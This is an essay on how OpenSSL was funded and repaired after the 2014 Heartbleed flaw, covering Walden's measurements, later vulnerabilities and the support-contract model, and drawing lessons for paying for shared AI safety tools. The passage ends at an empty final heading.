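# Funding shared software after Heartbleed, and what it suggests about paying for common AI safety tools

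## What Heartbleed was and why nobody had paid for OpenSSL

OpenSSL is an open-source library of encryption code, which anyone may read, use and change for free. Web servers, phones and many other products use it to keep communications private. On 7 April 2014 its developers disclosed a serious flaw, soon known as Heartbleed, that let an attacker anywhere on the internet read passwords and encryption keys from a server's memory. Reporters then discovered how little funding the library had. Later that month the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative (CII), through which large companies pooled funds for OpenSSL and other shared software.

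What happened to that money is evidence about whether one shocking incident can produce lasting investment in software that many organisations use but few pay for. This matters to people who build shared tools for testing AI systems.

### How the flaw worked

Websites whose addresses begin with "https" encrypt their traffic with a protocol called Transport Layer Security (TLS). An optional part of TLS, the heartbeat extension, lets either computer in a connection check that the other is still there. One computer sends a short message and the other sends the same content back. Each message contains a field stating the content's length, then the content, then random padding.

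In its advisory, OpenSSL (2014) attributed the fault to a missing bounds check, meaning that the code never compared the stated length with the length of what had arrived. Suppose a visitor's computer sends the five letters "hello" but gives the length as 60,000 bytes. A vulnerable server would reply with those five letters and the next 59,995 bytes in its memory. The repair adds the comparison and discards any message that fails it.

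The length field is two bytes long and cannot hold a number above 65,535, so a single reply could leak at most about 64 kilobytes. This limit gave little protection because an attacker could repeat the request. US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, said in *OpenSSL 'Heartbleed' vulnerability (CVE-2014-0160)* that an attacker could obtain secret keys, user names and passwords, and any other sensitive data that the service handled. Codenomicon, a security firm that found the flaw independently of Google, reports in *The Heartbleed Bug* that its engineers attacked the firm's own systems from outside and stole keys, passwords, emails and business documents without leaving anything abnormal in the logs.

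Stolen keys made the clean-up slow, because anyone who holds a site's secret key can impersonate the site even after its operator installs the corrected software. *The Human Side of Heartbleed* (Schneier, 2014) explains that after installing that software, operators also had to generate new keys and obtain new certificates (the digital documents used to verify a site's identity) before it made sense for users to change their passwords.

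Estimates of the flaw's reach vary because hardly anyone had looked at the heartbeat extension before the disclosure, and many popular sites fixed their servers within hours. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) estimates that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable. The upper figure is based on a scan two days after the disclosure, when about 60% of encrypted sites supported heartbeats and 91% of those ran web server software that was open to the flaw. This gives 55% if all of them had started out with a faulty version. The lower figure is based on earlier survey data about two newer versions of TLS, which OpenSSL first supported in the same release that introduced heartbeats. About 33% of sites offered one of those versions, and 73% of these ran the affected server software, which gives 24%.

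The 66% figure often repeated at the time was only the combined market share of Apache and nginx, two web servers that commonly use OpenSSL. Netcraft, a company that surveys the web, found heartbeats enabled on 17.5% of the encrypted sites in its own sample, which still meant about half a million certificates.

Few thefts are known. Durumeric and colleagues searched traffic records from four networks and found no attacks before the disclosure. Attempts from almost 700 sources followed, the first within a day. In one theft they describe, attackers took 28 bitcoin, then worth about $6,500, from 12 customers of the exchange BTCJam, which reimbursed the customers. Other thefts may have gone unnoticed because the attack left no trace in ordinary logs. Two months later, Schneier judged that the damage had been minimal but the expense of restoring security great. The organisations that had been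 using OpenSSL for free bore that expense, which gave them a financial reason to wish somebody had paid for better maintenance.

### OpenSSL before April 2014

A German graduate student wrote the faulty code as an unpaid volunteer for OpenSSL. A member of the team reviewed and approved it at the end of 2011, and the project released it in March 2012. Nobody reported the mistake for two years.

When Heartbleed came to light, the OpenSSL project was largely inactive and had a growing backlog of almost 1,500 unaddressed issues, according to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020). It had no release plan and no policy for handling vulnerabilities, and the team was still supporting a version from 2005. In *OpenSSL after HeartBleed* (2016), team members Hudson and Salz later called the source code "complex and arcane", hard to maintain and harder to contribute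 to. Salz told Threatpost, a security news site, that someone who sent in a correction might wait three months for a response.

Accounts differ on how many people maintained OpenSSL. Walden counts no full-time developers. Lee (2014), writing for Vox, cited a description of four core programmers, one of them full-time. In a February 2026 talk, *How the OpenSSL community was built on Heartbleed*, Ericson puts the number at one and a half maintainers (the people who review changes, fix faults and publish releases). Much of the disagreement is over whether to count Stephen Henson, the main developer, as full-time. He had no other job, but he lived on consulting work related to OpenSSL, not on a salary for maintaining it.

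The fullest account of OpenSSL's finances comes from an essay Steve Marquess published in the days after the disclosure. Marquess ran the OpenSSL Software Foundation, which raised revenue for the team. *More $ Less Heartbleed?* (Kerner, 2014) reported on the essay on 18 April. Outright donations came to about $2,000 a year. The foundation earned nearly everything else by selling consulting and support contracts, and its gross revenue had never exceeded $1 million in a year. Heartbleed brought in roughly 200 donations in a week, most of them for $5 or $10, totaling about $9,000. Marquess was grateful, but he thought it neither realistic nor appropriate to expect individuals to fund the project. He argued that the companies and governments that relied on OpenSSL should pay, and that at least six people should work on it full-time.

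According to the essay, OpenSSL was short of available developers as well as money. The foundation charged $250 an hour, and Marquess could have sold more hours than he had. About $100,000 of signed contract work was not getting done because none of the few qualified developers was free. At the hourly rate, that is 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work for one person. Most of the developers had day jobs, and they put those jobs, their families and the library itself ahead of paid extra work. A sudden large gift would have run into the same shortage. Marquess was asking for steady salaries, which might have eased it by letting people who already knew the code leave their other jobs.

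Customers also hardly ever paid for reviewing or tidying the existing code. With few exceptions, their contracts were for specific deliverables, such as a new feature or help with an unusual device. Much of the income came from validating a version of OpenSSL against FIPS 140-2, a standard that US government buyers require of encryption products. Hudson and Salz wrote in 2016 that such work had effectively funded the whole project for five years. Marquess thought the validation work did nothing for the library's overall quality and took scarce people away from improving it.

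It is hard to be sure that a better-funded team would have caught Heartbleed. In defending his colleagues, Marquess notes that the programmer who wrote the faulty code was no novice, having co-written the specification for heartbeats, and that large companies and government agencies with enormous resources used the library without reporting the mistake. Hudson and Salz add that outside auditors and all the existing code analysis tools missed it. The stronger argument for funding is the general state of the project, since a team that cannot read its own fault reports is likely to leave other serious mistakes in place.

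### Why each user left the bill to others

Economists call something a public good when many people can use it at once and nobody can easily exclude those who do not pay. A repair to OpenSSL fits this description well, because once one company has paid for it, every other user can download it. Varian argues in *System Reliability and Free Riding* that a system's reliability often depends on the efforts of many people, and that voluntary effort may fall short because each person can free-ride, enjoying the result while leaving the work to others.

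An invented example shows why firms may not pay for shared software even when all of them would gain from paying. Ten firms use the same library. Each can contribute $100,000 a year to its upkeep, and every contribution pays for work that saves each of the ten firms $30,000. If all ten contribute, each firm spends $100,000 and saves $300,000. But each firm's own contribution costs it $100,000 and saves it only $30,000.

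| Firms that contribute | Net gain for a contributor | Net gain for a non-contributor |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | $200,000 | n/a |
| Nine | $170,000 | $270,000 |
| One | −$70,000 | $30,000 |
| None | n/a | $0 |

A firm is $70,000 better off keeping its money, whatever the other nine do. If all ten reason this way, they end up on the bottom row, each $200,000 worse off than if all had paid.

The example assumes that contributions add up, which Varian calls total effort. He distinguishes this from weakest link, where the outcome depends on the least effort, and best shot, where it depends on the greatest. Spotting a bug like Heartbleed looks more like best shot, since one careful reader could have protected everyone. That makes it especially easy for each company to assume that someone else is reading the code. Schneier observed that thousands of large companies used OpenSSL for free and that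 none took the time to review the code after its release.

One way out of the trap is for a very large user to pay alone, which it may do if it gains enough. Google, for example, did some of the work through Neel Mehta of its security team, who was the first to find the flaw. Another way is for a project to sell something it can withhold. Economists call something a club good if many people can share it but only those who pay or belong can use it. A support contract, under which a company pays a project's staff for help, fixes or longer maintenance, is somewhat like this, because the staff can answer paying customers first. Marquess sold such contracts and thought them the most useful kind of income. He also admitted that the team would usually have dealt with the reported problems anyway, though more slowly, which weakens the reason to buy one.

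Free riding also cannot be the whole explanation, because it implies a choice, and many firms never made one. Marquess told Threatpost that most companies had no idea they used OpenSSL. A public disaster can make such firms aware. Heartbleed was a focusing event, a sudden and visible harm that pushes a known but neglected problem onto decision-makers' agendas. After April 2014, a technology executive could hardly claim not to know about OpenSSL. But the incentives in the table had not changed, which is a reason to doubt that attention alone would sustain the funding.

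### AI safety tools and three tests

AI safety tooling is shared software for testing, inspecting or monitoring AI systems. It includes frameworks for running evaluations, which are repeatable tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, and interpretability libraries, which help researchers examine the computations inside a model. Much of this software is open-source, so a company, a university and a government institute can all rely on the same code. If one of them pays to fix a faulty test, the others get the fix free, so each has the same motive as OpenSSL's users to let someone else pay. Failures may also be harder to notice, because a broken evaluation can keep producing plausible scores, which people may use to make decisions about a model.

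Three questions apply to each attempt to fund shared software, whether for encryption or for AI safety: did money arrive, did it last, and did it fix the fault that prompted it? The first counts only money that a project could spend, not promises or expressions of concern. The second can only be answered some years later, when the incident has left the news and the first grants have run out. For the third, OpenSSL had two faults to consider. One was the bug itself, a missing comparison in the code, and Adam Langley and Bodo Moeller had prepared the fix before the public had heard of Heartbleed or any company had pledged money. The other, which new money might fix, was the project's condition: too few people who knew the code, too little review, and a queue of almost 1,500 issues that nobody had time to address.

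## OpenSSL from 2014: what the new money and attention repaired

Money reached OpenSSL within weeks of Heartbleed. By the end of April 2014, Nokia Solutions and Networks had announced the largest single contribution in the project's history, to be spread over two years, according to the networking news site SDxCentral. Smartisan, a Chinese phone maker, gave one million yuan (about $160,000) in May and again in December. Marquess (2014), in *Another record-breaking donation from Smartisan Technology*, ranked those two gifts as the largest so far, so Nokia's was presumably smaller.

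The money paid salaries, as Marquess had asked in April. According to Salz (2017), in *Software Engineering and OpenSSL is not an oxymoron*, the CII funded two developers and donations funded two more. Marquess names three people funded by donations. The first Smartisan gift helped pay for Matt Caswell, and Richard Levitte and Geoff Thorpe were added after the second. The counts may differ because Thorpe still needed about a month to leave another job. OpenSSL therefore went from roughly one full-time developer to four or five in under a year, a little short of the six Marquess had wanted.

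The OpenSSL team first met in person in October 2014, when 11 of its 15 members gathered in Düsseldorf with support from the CII. Nextgov's *How These 11 Geeks Will Make the Internet More Secure* (2014) reports that only two members then worked on OpenSSL full-time, and that many people at the surrounding conference had already stopped thinking about Heartbleed. The team had not met earlier partly because members feared being arrested under US encryption export controls if they met in the United States, according to Threatpost. News of POODLE, a flaw in an outdated encryption protocol, broke during the meeting. The emergency helped the members get to know each other, according to notes on a later talk by Hudson, published as *Tim Hudson, Cryptsoft* (2016).

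The team also wrote down how it would work. A roadmap in June 2014 listed the project's known problems and its objectives. From July, a core member had to review and approve every change. This rule alone would not have stopped Heartbleed, because a colleague had reviewed that code too. In 2017 the team raised the requirement to two approvals. At the Düsseldorf meeting, the team drafted policies on releases, security and coding style. By the end of 2014, each version had an end-of-support date. When researchers disclosed DROWN, another serious flaw, in 2016, the team had a set procedure to follow. In iTnews' *Stemming Heartbleed with the human element*, Hudson said that sorting out the people was the most important part of the recovery.

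### How Walden measured the change

Walden studied OpenSSL's code, list of vulnerabilities and record of changes up to the end of 2019, using a method called regression discontinuity. This method fits one straight line to a measure's monthly values before a chosen date and another to the values after it. If the second line starts well above or below where the first one ends, something changed at about that date. The method assumes that the first line would have continued if nothing had changed.

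Both lines fit into one equation:

$$y = a + b\,m + D\,(J + k\,m) + e$$

Here $y$ is the measure's value in a given month, and $m$ is the number of months since the cutoff, which is negative for earlier months. $D$ is 0 before the cutoff and 1 from then on. Until then, the part in brackets drops out, leaving a line with slope $b$ that reaches the height $a$ at the cutoff. From the cutoff on, the line starts at $a + J$ and has slope $b + k$. So $J$ is the sudden jump, and $k$ is the change in trend. $e$ is the difference between the actual value and the line in that month.

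With April 2014 as the cutoff, commits (recorded changes to the code) jumped from about 46 a month ($a$) to about 169, an increase of about 122 ($J$). The standard error of the jump is 31, so the plausible range is roughly 60 to 185 extra commits a month. That range is probably too narrow, because it treats each month as independent and the team worked in spurts, but a jump of zero is very hard to reconcile with the data. Neither slope differs reliably from zero, so the change is close to a simple step.

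For the code itself Walden used a later cutoff, February 2015, when the team began its large clean-up. These are the fitted levels on either side of each cutoff:

| Measure | Cutoff | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | April 2014 | 46 | 169 |
| Authors per month | April 2014 | 7 | 21 |
| Statements of code | February 2015 | 113,341 | 101,081 |
| Deepest nesting of code blocks | February 2015 | 13 | 7 |
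| Average cyclomatic complexity | February 2015 | 8.5 | 7.9 |
| Style inconsistency index | February 2015 | 57.0 | 4.1 |

Cyclomatic complexity counts the separate routes through code, so a lower number usually means the code is easier to follow and test. Deep nesting, where one condition sits inside another, makes code hard to read.

OpenSSL gained many contributors after Heartbleed, but most of them contributed only once. Walden counts 51 people who wrote commits in the 16 years before Heartbleed and 554 in the five and a half years after it. Of the later group, 331 people, or 60%, contributed exactly once, compared with ten of the earlier group. The number who contributed more than once still rose more than fivefold, from 41 to 223. Some of the increase may reflect a change in how commits were credited, if team members had earlier recorded outsiders' fixes under their own names.

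The 10.8% fall in statements came largely from deleting code. In the 25 months after Heartbleed, developers removed 315 source files in 126 commits that only deleted files. Many of the files supported obsolete computers or were unmaintained demonstrations. Others implemented SSLv2, the insecure old protocol that DROWN exploited. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, had told Threatpost that OpenSSL had accumulated a lot of "cruft" and that nobody was interested in reworking it.

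Testing improved more slowly. The number of unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual functions, rose from 42 at the time of Heartbleed to 152 in version 1.1.1. Test coverage, the share of code that the tests run, rose from 54.6% in 2016 to 64.2% in 2019, which left more than a third of the code untested. No one measured coverage before 2016, so the full improvement is unknown.

Another sign of progress is that OpenSSL qualified in February 2016 for the CII's Best Practices badge, which has 66 criteria for running an open-source project. OpenSSL met 62% of them before Heartbleed. I would be wary of reading too much into this, because the CII was also paying OpenSSL's developers and projects fill in the application themselves.

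 The badge is evidence of better procedures, and only indirectly of safer code.

Two outside audits examined the code. The CII commissioned the first, which the Open Crypto Audit Project carried out on version 1.1.0 in 2016. The auditors reported two possible ways to run an attacker's code and two possible ways to crash a program, though only one entry in OpenSSL's vulnerability list credits the auditors. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund published a second audit in 2019, which concentrated on version 1.1.1's new TLS 1.3 code and its random number generator. It found two ways to crash a program, and the OpenSSL team fixed both before release. The auditors also advised more consistent checks for null pointers, which don't point to any valid memory and crash a program that tries to use them.

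### Why more reported flaws can mean safer software

Walden counts 64 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL before 2014, or four a year. There were 91 from 2014 to 2016, or 30 a year, and 22 from 2017 to 2019, or about seven a year. These higher rates seem at first to suggest that the repair did not work.

The number of reported flaws depends on how many exist and how hard people look. Suppose a library contains 200 undiscovered flaws. If people find 2% of them in a year, the project reports four. If they search harder and find 15%, it reports 30, and the library has 30 fewer flaws once developers fix them. Someone who saw only the two counts would wrongly conclude that the library was more dangerous in the year with 30 reports.

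The age of the faulty code helps show whether more flaws were found because people searched harder or because the programming got worse. Only five of the 91 flaws found from 2014 to 2016 were in code written after Heartbleed, so the team was mostly clearing out old mistakes. Five is a minimum, however, because some flaws in the newer code may not have been found by the end of 2016. Code from 2015 or 2016 had been public for a year or two at most by then, and Heartbleed itself had gone unnoticed for two years.

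The figures for 2017 to 2019 are also encouraging. The average severity of the flaws found fell to 4.2 on a ten-point scale, from 5.6 before Heartbleed. The number found each year was close to the average of seven for the last four years before Heartbleed, although far more people and tools were examining the code. The severity average is based on only 22 flaws, so it is not very precise, but it suggests that fewer serious flaws were left for the methods of the time to find.

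### What caused the improvement

Regression discontinuity can show when a project changed more easily than it can show why. Walden picked February 2015 because the graphs showed a sudden shift in nesting and style then. A test for a jump at a date chosen that way is almost bound to find one. The team also reformatted the whole library that month, which explains the fall in style inconsistency. Reformatting normally changes a program's layout but not its logic, so some of the fall in nesting may reflect how the measuring tool reads layout. The later trend is better evidence because complexity kept falling after 2016, long after the reformatting was over.

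Walden's study had no comparison project. Many open-source projects adopted automated testing and fuzzing (feeding a program large numbers of odd inputs to expose faults) during these years, and OpenSSL might have done some of this without Heartbleed. Comparing it with a similar library that had no emergency would have given some idea of how much, and Walden planned comparisons with GnuTLS and BoringSSL. The study's only interview was with Rich Salz, an Akamai engineer who joined the OpenSSL team a couple of months after Heartbleed and helped make the changes. Hudson, the source of much of the other testimony, was also on the team.

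Even if Heartbleed caused all of the improvement, the CII's money was only one result of it. Salaries, new volunteers and worldwide publicity arrived within months of each other. According to Threatpost, Hudson joked about a "Kardashian effect" because press coverage had sent so many researchers looking for the next Heartbleed. Google later began testing OpenSSL through OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source projects. Sixteen entries in the vulnerability list name the technique that found the flaw; all of them name fuzzing, and nine credit OSS-Fuzz. None of that work appears in OpenSSL's accounts as a donation. The team had asked outsiders to fuzz parts of the library in slides by one of its members (Käsper, 2015).

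The timing helps separate these causes a little. Commits rose right after the disclosure, but only two people were working full-time six months later, so volunteers and publicity probably account for much of the early increase. The thorough restructuring began in 2015, once more of the paid team was in place.

Free tools had also achieved little while nobody had time to act on their results. Coverity, a company whose software scans source code for mistakes, first scanned OpenSSL in 2006. Developers noted fixes prompted by its scans until January 2009, then not again until May 2014. Salz told Threatpost that developers used to avoid touching the code because they had little time to repair anything they broke. Salaries therefore probably mattered a great deal for the restructuring and for handling outsiders' reports. Publicity did more to find the flaws. One project's history isn't enough to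 put a percentage on either contribution.

### The case for replacing OpenSSL

Some programmers thought the money should go elsewhere. Soon after Heartbleed, the developers of OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, copied OpenSSL's code to start a separate version, or fork, called LibreSSL. Google made its own fork, BoringSSL, for Android and the Chrome browser. Both teams started by deleting old encryption methods and support for unusual computers.

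Readers of the Linux news site LWN argued over funding OpenSSL in comments on *The Linux Foundation's fund for critical projects* (2014), a notice of the CII's launch. One, citing LibreSSL's developers, said that OpenSSL's team was not responsible enough to deserve funding and that the money should help LibreSSL run on other systems. Another complained of a perverse incentive, because the people who had written a flaw got money when it was exposed.

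Readers also argued about FIPS, a US government standard. Income from FIPS validation work had kept OpenSSL solvent, but LibreSSL's leaders did not intend to support the standard. Some readers agreed, saying that programmers cannot correct validated code without paying to have it validated again. Others replied that the heartbeat code was probably outside the validated part, and that companies selling to the government provided much of the Linux Foundation's income.

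The best reply to the critics was that everyone already depended on OpenSSL. A replacement protects only the users who switch, and rewriting programs to work with an unrelated library would have cost far more than repairing OpenSSL or a compatible fork. One reader added that LibreSSL already had a foundation to collect donations and did not seem to need help. Walden notes that five years later OpenSSL was still the most common TLS library on public web servers, so repairing it reached more servers than improving any fork could have. The study did not examine the forks, so it does not show that OpenSSL became safer than they were. The forks also helped OpenSSL somewhat, because by 2017 its developers could run BoringSSL's tests on their own code, according to Salz.

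### What the repair left behind

OpenSSL's developers still write mainly in C, which does not check whether a program stays within its allotted memory. Programmers have to remember to add each check themselves, and Heartbleed was caused by a missing comparison. Deleting old code leaves fewer places to forget a check, but the code later grew again. Version 1.1.0, released in 2016, was the only major release smaller than the one before it. Version 1.1.1, two years later, had 116,486 statements, 15% more than 1.1.0 and 16% more than the version in which Heartbleed first appeared.

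OpenSSL's newer code also contained memory errors. In November 2022 the project fixed two High-severity buffer overflows in the way version 3.0 read email addresses in certificates. A buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. A January 2026 advisory described another High-severity overflow, in which the library copied a field from an incoming encrypted message into a fixed space without checking that the field would fit. Heartbleed also came from a missing length check, though it read too much memory rather than writing too much. The 2026 flaw affects version 3.0 and later but not 1.1.1, so it entered the code after the reforms and presumably passed the two-person review.

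Researchers at AISLE, a company whose AI system searches code for flaws, had reported all twelve vulnerabilities in that January advisory. AISLE wrote that some of them dated back to 1998. The advisory can't confirm this, because the oldest version it covers is 1.0.2, from January 2015. Most of the flaws were in fairly recent code. Three affect 1.0.2, four more go back to 1.1.1, from 2018, and the remaining five, including the High-severity one, affect only 3.0 and later.

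Some old flaws survived, though. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 1.0.2* lists one that AISLE's Stanislav Fort found in 2025 in code for decrypting password-protected messages. That code was already in version 1.0.2, released in January 2015. In June 2026, OpenSSL credited Thai Duong of the security firm Calif, working with Anthropic and its AI model Claude, with finding a more serious flaw, rated High severity. When checking the signature on a specially made message, the library could release memory that the calling program was still using, which might let an attacker crash the program or possibly take control of it. That flaw also goes back to 1.0.2, so it outlasted the clean-up, both audits and years of fuzzing. It affects programs that use an older set of functions for signed messages such as secure email, a much smaller group than the websites exposed to Heartbleed.

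The two advisories and OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.5* together list more than 60 flaws published between January and 17 November 2026, twice the yearly rate of 2014 to 2016. AI tools were making it much easier to search for flaws, so this rise is no better evidence of declining quality than the earlier one was. The ages of the flaws are more informative. At least 17 affect version 1.0.2. At least 14 are in OpenSSL's support for QUIC, a newer way of carrying encrypted web traffic that the team began adding in version 3.2. Several others are missing checks for null pointers, which the 2019 auditors had warned about.

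One of the 17 older flaws resembles Heartbleed in its effect. Laurent Gaffie of the firm Secorizon found it in the code for DTLS, a variant of TLS for connections that can lose data. If OpenSSL has to resend an earlier message while partway through sending another, it can start reading from the wrong place and send the other computer whatever is in memory past the end of the message. The OpenSSL project rated the flaw High and published the fix on 29 September 2026, more than eleven years after the oldest affected version was released.

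## How OpenSSL has been paid for since the emergency

The grants that followed Heartbleed had run out long before OpenSSL's developers fixed the flaws of 2026. In an August account of its finances, OpenSSL (2023) wrote that the CII had paid two developers for three years, but it gave no end date. If the salaries began in 2014, they stopped in about 2017, and the team discussed new ways to raise money at a meeting that year. OpenSSL was grateful for the CII's help but had always regarded it as temporary.

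OpenSSL did not find dependable income until 2020. The team first tried selling one-off work, such as support for a particular type of computer. In 2018 OpenSSL announced that Akamai, Blue Cedar, NetApp, Oracle and VMware were sponsoring a new round of FIPS validation. These deals helped but did not produce reliable revenue, and neither did sponsorship, which varied from year to year. In August 2023 the project had eight corporate sponsors. At the minimum rates in OpenSSL's *Sponsorship and Donations*, they would together have given at least $115,000 a year, enough for perhaps one developer.

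Support contracts have been OpenSSL's main source of income since 2020. The project had just over 70 of them in August 2023, after a year of rapid growth. They paid for eight people to work full-time on engineering, management and administration, and the project was interviewing for three or four more posts.

### What support customers buy

Marquess already sold support before Heartbleed, but the team would usually have fixed a customer's problem even without a contract. The newer contracts include fixes for old versions and FIPS certificates in the customer's own name, which OpenSSL withholds from people who don't pay. Both are club goods, sold alongside a library that is still free.

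Companies pay for fixes to old versions because replacing a library takes work. OpenSSL designates some releases for long-term support. Version 1.1.1, one of these, received free security fixes for five years, until 11 September 2023. A company whose product relies on 1.1.1 can adapt the product to a newer version or buy a premium contract and keep receiving fixes. OpenSSL (2023) set no end date for the paid fixes and said it would provide them for as long as that was commercially viable. The serious flaw that Duong reported in 2026 affected seven versions. OpenSSL offered fixes for the five newer versions to everyone, but offered fixes for 1.1.1 and 1.0.2 only to premium customers.

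FIPS certificates sell because suppliers to the US government need them and getting one is slow. OpenSSL's first attempt began in 2003. According to an article excerpted on dotat.at, the government's money for it ran out after six months, and in 2006 the government still wanted more work on the code. A company can now avoid most of this by getting a copy of OpenSSL's certificate with its own name on it. In March, OpenSSL (2023) offered each premium customer one of these "rebrandings" a year at no extra charge. OpenSSL pays a testing company, Intertek Acumen Security, to arrange it. The new certificate covers the same platforms as the original, and the customer can pay the testing company to add others. OpenSSL (2023) reported that the first three customers had their certificates by June.

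Certificates and versions both expire, which gives customers a reason to buy again. The FIPS 140-2 certificate for version 3.0 was due to lapse in September 2026, the same month free fixes for that version were due to end. The team submitted version 3.1 for validation under the newer FIPS 140-3 standard in December 2023 and received the replacement certificate in 2025.

Premium customers may also learn of serious flaws before the public does. OpenSSL had ruled this out after Heartbleed, and its security policy from 2014 said, "You can not pay us to get security patches in advance." OpenSSL's *Early access to security issues for support customers?* (2018) proposed removing that statement so that the team could consider new funding models. The team wasn't sure companies would want to buy advance notice, because OpenSSL had only one High-severity flaw in 2017. According to OpenSSL's *Security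 Policy Update on prenotifications* (2020), the management committee voted that year to allow advance notice for premium customers. The benefit is presumably worth more now, since OpenSSL disclosed High-severity flaws in January, June and September 2026.

### Users who can neither pay nor upgrade

The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, have decided to stop supporting old versions of OpenSSL. *Dropping old OpenSSL* gives the end dates as December 2025 for version 1.0.2 and June 2026 for version 1.1.1. The developers reasoned that these versions would soon be insecure for anyone not paying for fixes, so almost everyone still using them would be a paying customer. They will still sell support for curl with 1.1.1 for as long as customers want it. A company that buys support for both OpenSSL and curl can keep an old product running with current fixes,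 while users of the same product who can't pay lose the OpenSSL fixes and then new versions of curl.

Other open-source projects can be left out too. In December 2020, FreeBSD, a free operating system, warned users that its version 11.4 contained a flawed copy of OpenSSL. OpenSSL was giving the patch only to premium customers, and FreeBSD had no access to it. On the FreeBSD mailing list, under the title *Patches for OpenSSL*, a reader asked whether money was the only obstacle and, if so, how much was needed.

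Staying on the free versions also takes work. Alpha-Omega's *AO Quarterly Report 2025 Q3* (2025), from a Linux Foundation fund for open-source security, calls the move to OpenSSL 3.5 a major blocker for FreeBSD 15.0. FreeBSD had to switch because free support for 3.0 would end in 2026, only months after the planned release, whereas support for 3.5 would last until 2030. Pierre Pronchery, who led the work, had to get the new library to build on every type of computer FreeBSD supports.

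Some users without a contract are still protected. The fixes for current versions are public, so a skilled programmer can often adapt them to an older one, and some operating system vendors support old copies of OpenSSL on their own schedules. The people most exposed have an old product that no vendor maintains and nobody who can adapt the fixes for them.

### The Corporation and the Foundation

By March 2024, contracts were covering OpenSSL's costs, and it stopped accepting individual donations that month as it began a reorganisation. The OpenSSL Foundation later said it had first wanted to understand its finances under the new structure. Ericson (2025), in *Using Conway's Law for good*, gives another reason: it is hard to know what to do with donations when a project can sustain itself commercially. The Foundation resumed accepting individual donations in December 2024.

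The reorganisation produced two independent bodies with equal authority over the library. The OpenSSL Corporation mainly serves commercial users and sells the support contracts. The OpenSSL Foundation mainly serves everyone else, including individuals, academics and other open-source projects, and relies on donations. According to OpenSSL's *New Governance Structure and New Projects under the Mission* (2024), each body has ten voting members and its own board, and the two boards replaced the single committee that had run the project.

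The OpenSSL Corporation (2026) reported that all of its 2025 revenue came from support contracts, with no donations, sponsorships or one-time income. Its announcement doesn't give the amount. The Corporation had planned 2025 as a year of investment and finished it close to break-even. It grew to 21 staff, nearly double its earlier capacity.

The Corporation also reported that 86% of customers renewed. That is a good rate, but the Corporation still needs a steady supply of new customers, because if 86% renewed every year, only 47% of the original group would be left after five years. Multi-year agreements, which became more common in 2025, slow the losses. Customers' reasons for buying also change. The earliest customers mostly wanted a year or two of fixes for 1.0.2 while they moved to version 3, and many who joined in 2023 wanted a FIPS certificate.

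The Foundation's income is less secure. In December 2024 it was paying for new staff and programmes out of reserves, and it planned to rely almost entirely on fundraising in future. When the OpenSSL Foundation (2024) announced its first annual report, for the year to July 2024, it thanked NetApp, Microsoft, Shiguredo, beslist.nl, Mercedes-Benz, Sakura Internet and Bloomberg, a platinum sponsor. Platinum sponsorship had started at $50,000 a year. The announcement gave no figure for total income. The Foundation has since added a higher tier for supporters who commit at least $100,000, according to the OpenSSL Foundation's *Our Supporters*. Some companies give services instead of money, such as AISLE, which provides access to its tool for finding flaws.

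Tax law has made fundraising harder. The Foundation is a non-profit company but was not a tax-exempt charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which deters some American donors. In August 2025 Software in the Public Interest (SPI), a charity that holds money for open-source projects, offered to accept donations and pay expenses on the Foundation's behalf. Under its resolution (SPI, 2025), SPI would try to keep the donated money in charitable use if the Foundation went bankrupt or a for-profit company absorbed it.

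### Who does the work

The project's own statistics divide contributions by employer. The 2025 figures come from OpenSSL, and those for 2026, which run to early November, from a later OpenSSL count:

| Group | Commits, 2025 | Reviews, 2025 | Commits, 2026 | Reviews, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL Corporation | 31.7% | 32.7% | 37.8% | 48.8% |
| OpenSSL Foundation | 18.2% | 39.1% | 24.7% | 29.5% |
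| Other companies | 29.5% | 26.0% | 12.9% | 18.5% |
| Individuals | 20.6% | 2.2% | 24.6% | 3.1% |

People on the two bodies' payrolls made half of the 4,555 commits in 2025 and did 72% of the reviews. Review is the work OpenSSL most lacked in 2014, and hardly anyone does it unpaid. Individuals made a fifth of the commits but did only about 2% of the reviews. These figures probably overstate volunteers' share, because the statistics seem to count some people with relevant jobs as individuals. For instance, Joshua Rogers made 204 commits in 2025, and OpenSSL's June 2026 advisory lists Rogers's affiliation as AISLE.

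Most of the help from other companies comes from very few people. Oracle accounted for 555 commits in 2025, and two of its engineers, Paul Dale and Shane Lontis, wrote 553 of them. Siemens's total was 251, the same number credited to David von Oheimb. These three people made about 60% of the commits from outside companies. If one of them changes jobs or assignments, much of the corporate contribution can disappear. Dale's count fell from 455 in 2025 to 111 in the first ten months of 2026, and Oracle's total fell to 230.

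The Corporation's share of reviews rose from 23.9% in 2024 to nearly half in 2026, according to OpenSSL. Some of this rise may reflect reviewers moving from one body to the other, since Tomáš Mráz alone did a quarter of all reviews in 2025. Even so, support contracts now pay for more of the library's reviewing than any other source.

### Did the emergency money build this?

OpenSSL had one or two maintainers before Heartbleed, and a decade later it had two organisations with paid staff. The CII's emergency grant is better described as bridge funding than as the origin of this lasting institution. Bridge funding is short-term money that keeps a project running until it finds a longer-term source. The project already sold support, consulting and FIPS work before 2014, and the Corporation is now funded entirely by a larger version of that business.

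The old business would have struggled to grow this much without the reforms, though, because it already had too few developers to do the work it had sold. Once the CII and donors were paying its developers, the team also set end-of-support dates. These matter commercially because a project can't sell fixes for old versions while it still gives them away. The salaries also helped keep people who knew the code. Matt Caswell and Richard Levitte, who were paid from donations after Heartbleed, were still among the 20 most active contributors in 2025.

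Some of the growth might have happened without grants, since many companies learned from Heartbleed that they depended on OpenSSL, and some might have bought support anyway. But it is hard to see who would have provided that support with so few developers available.

The CII salaries also ended too soon. For roughly three years afterward, OpenSSL got by on sponsors, feature contracts and whatever else it could find. It had advantages that many projects lack, including an existing FIPS business and users who would find it expensive to switch. A project with nothing to sell might have lost its developers before it found another way to pay them.

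### Do paying customers set the priorities?

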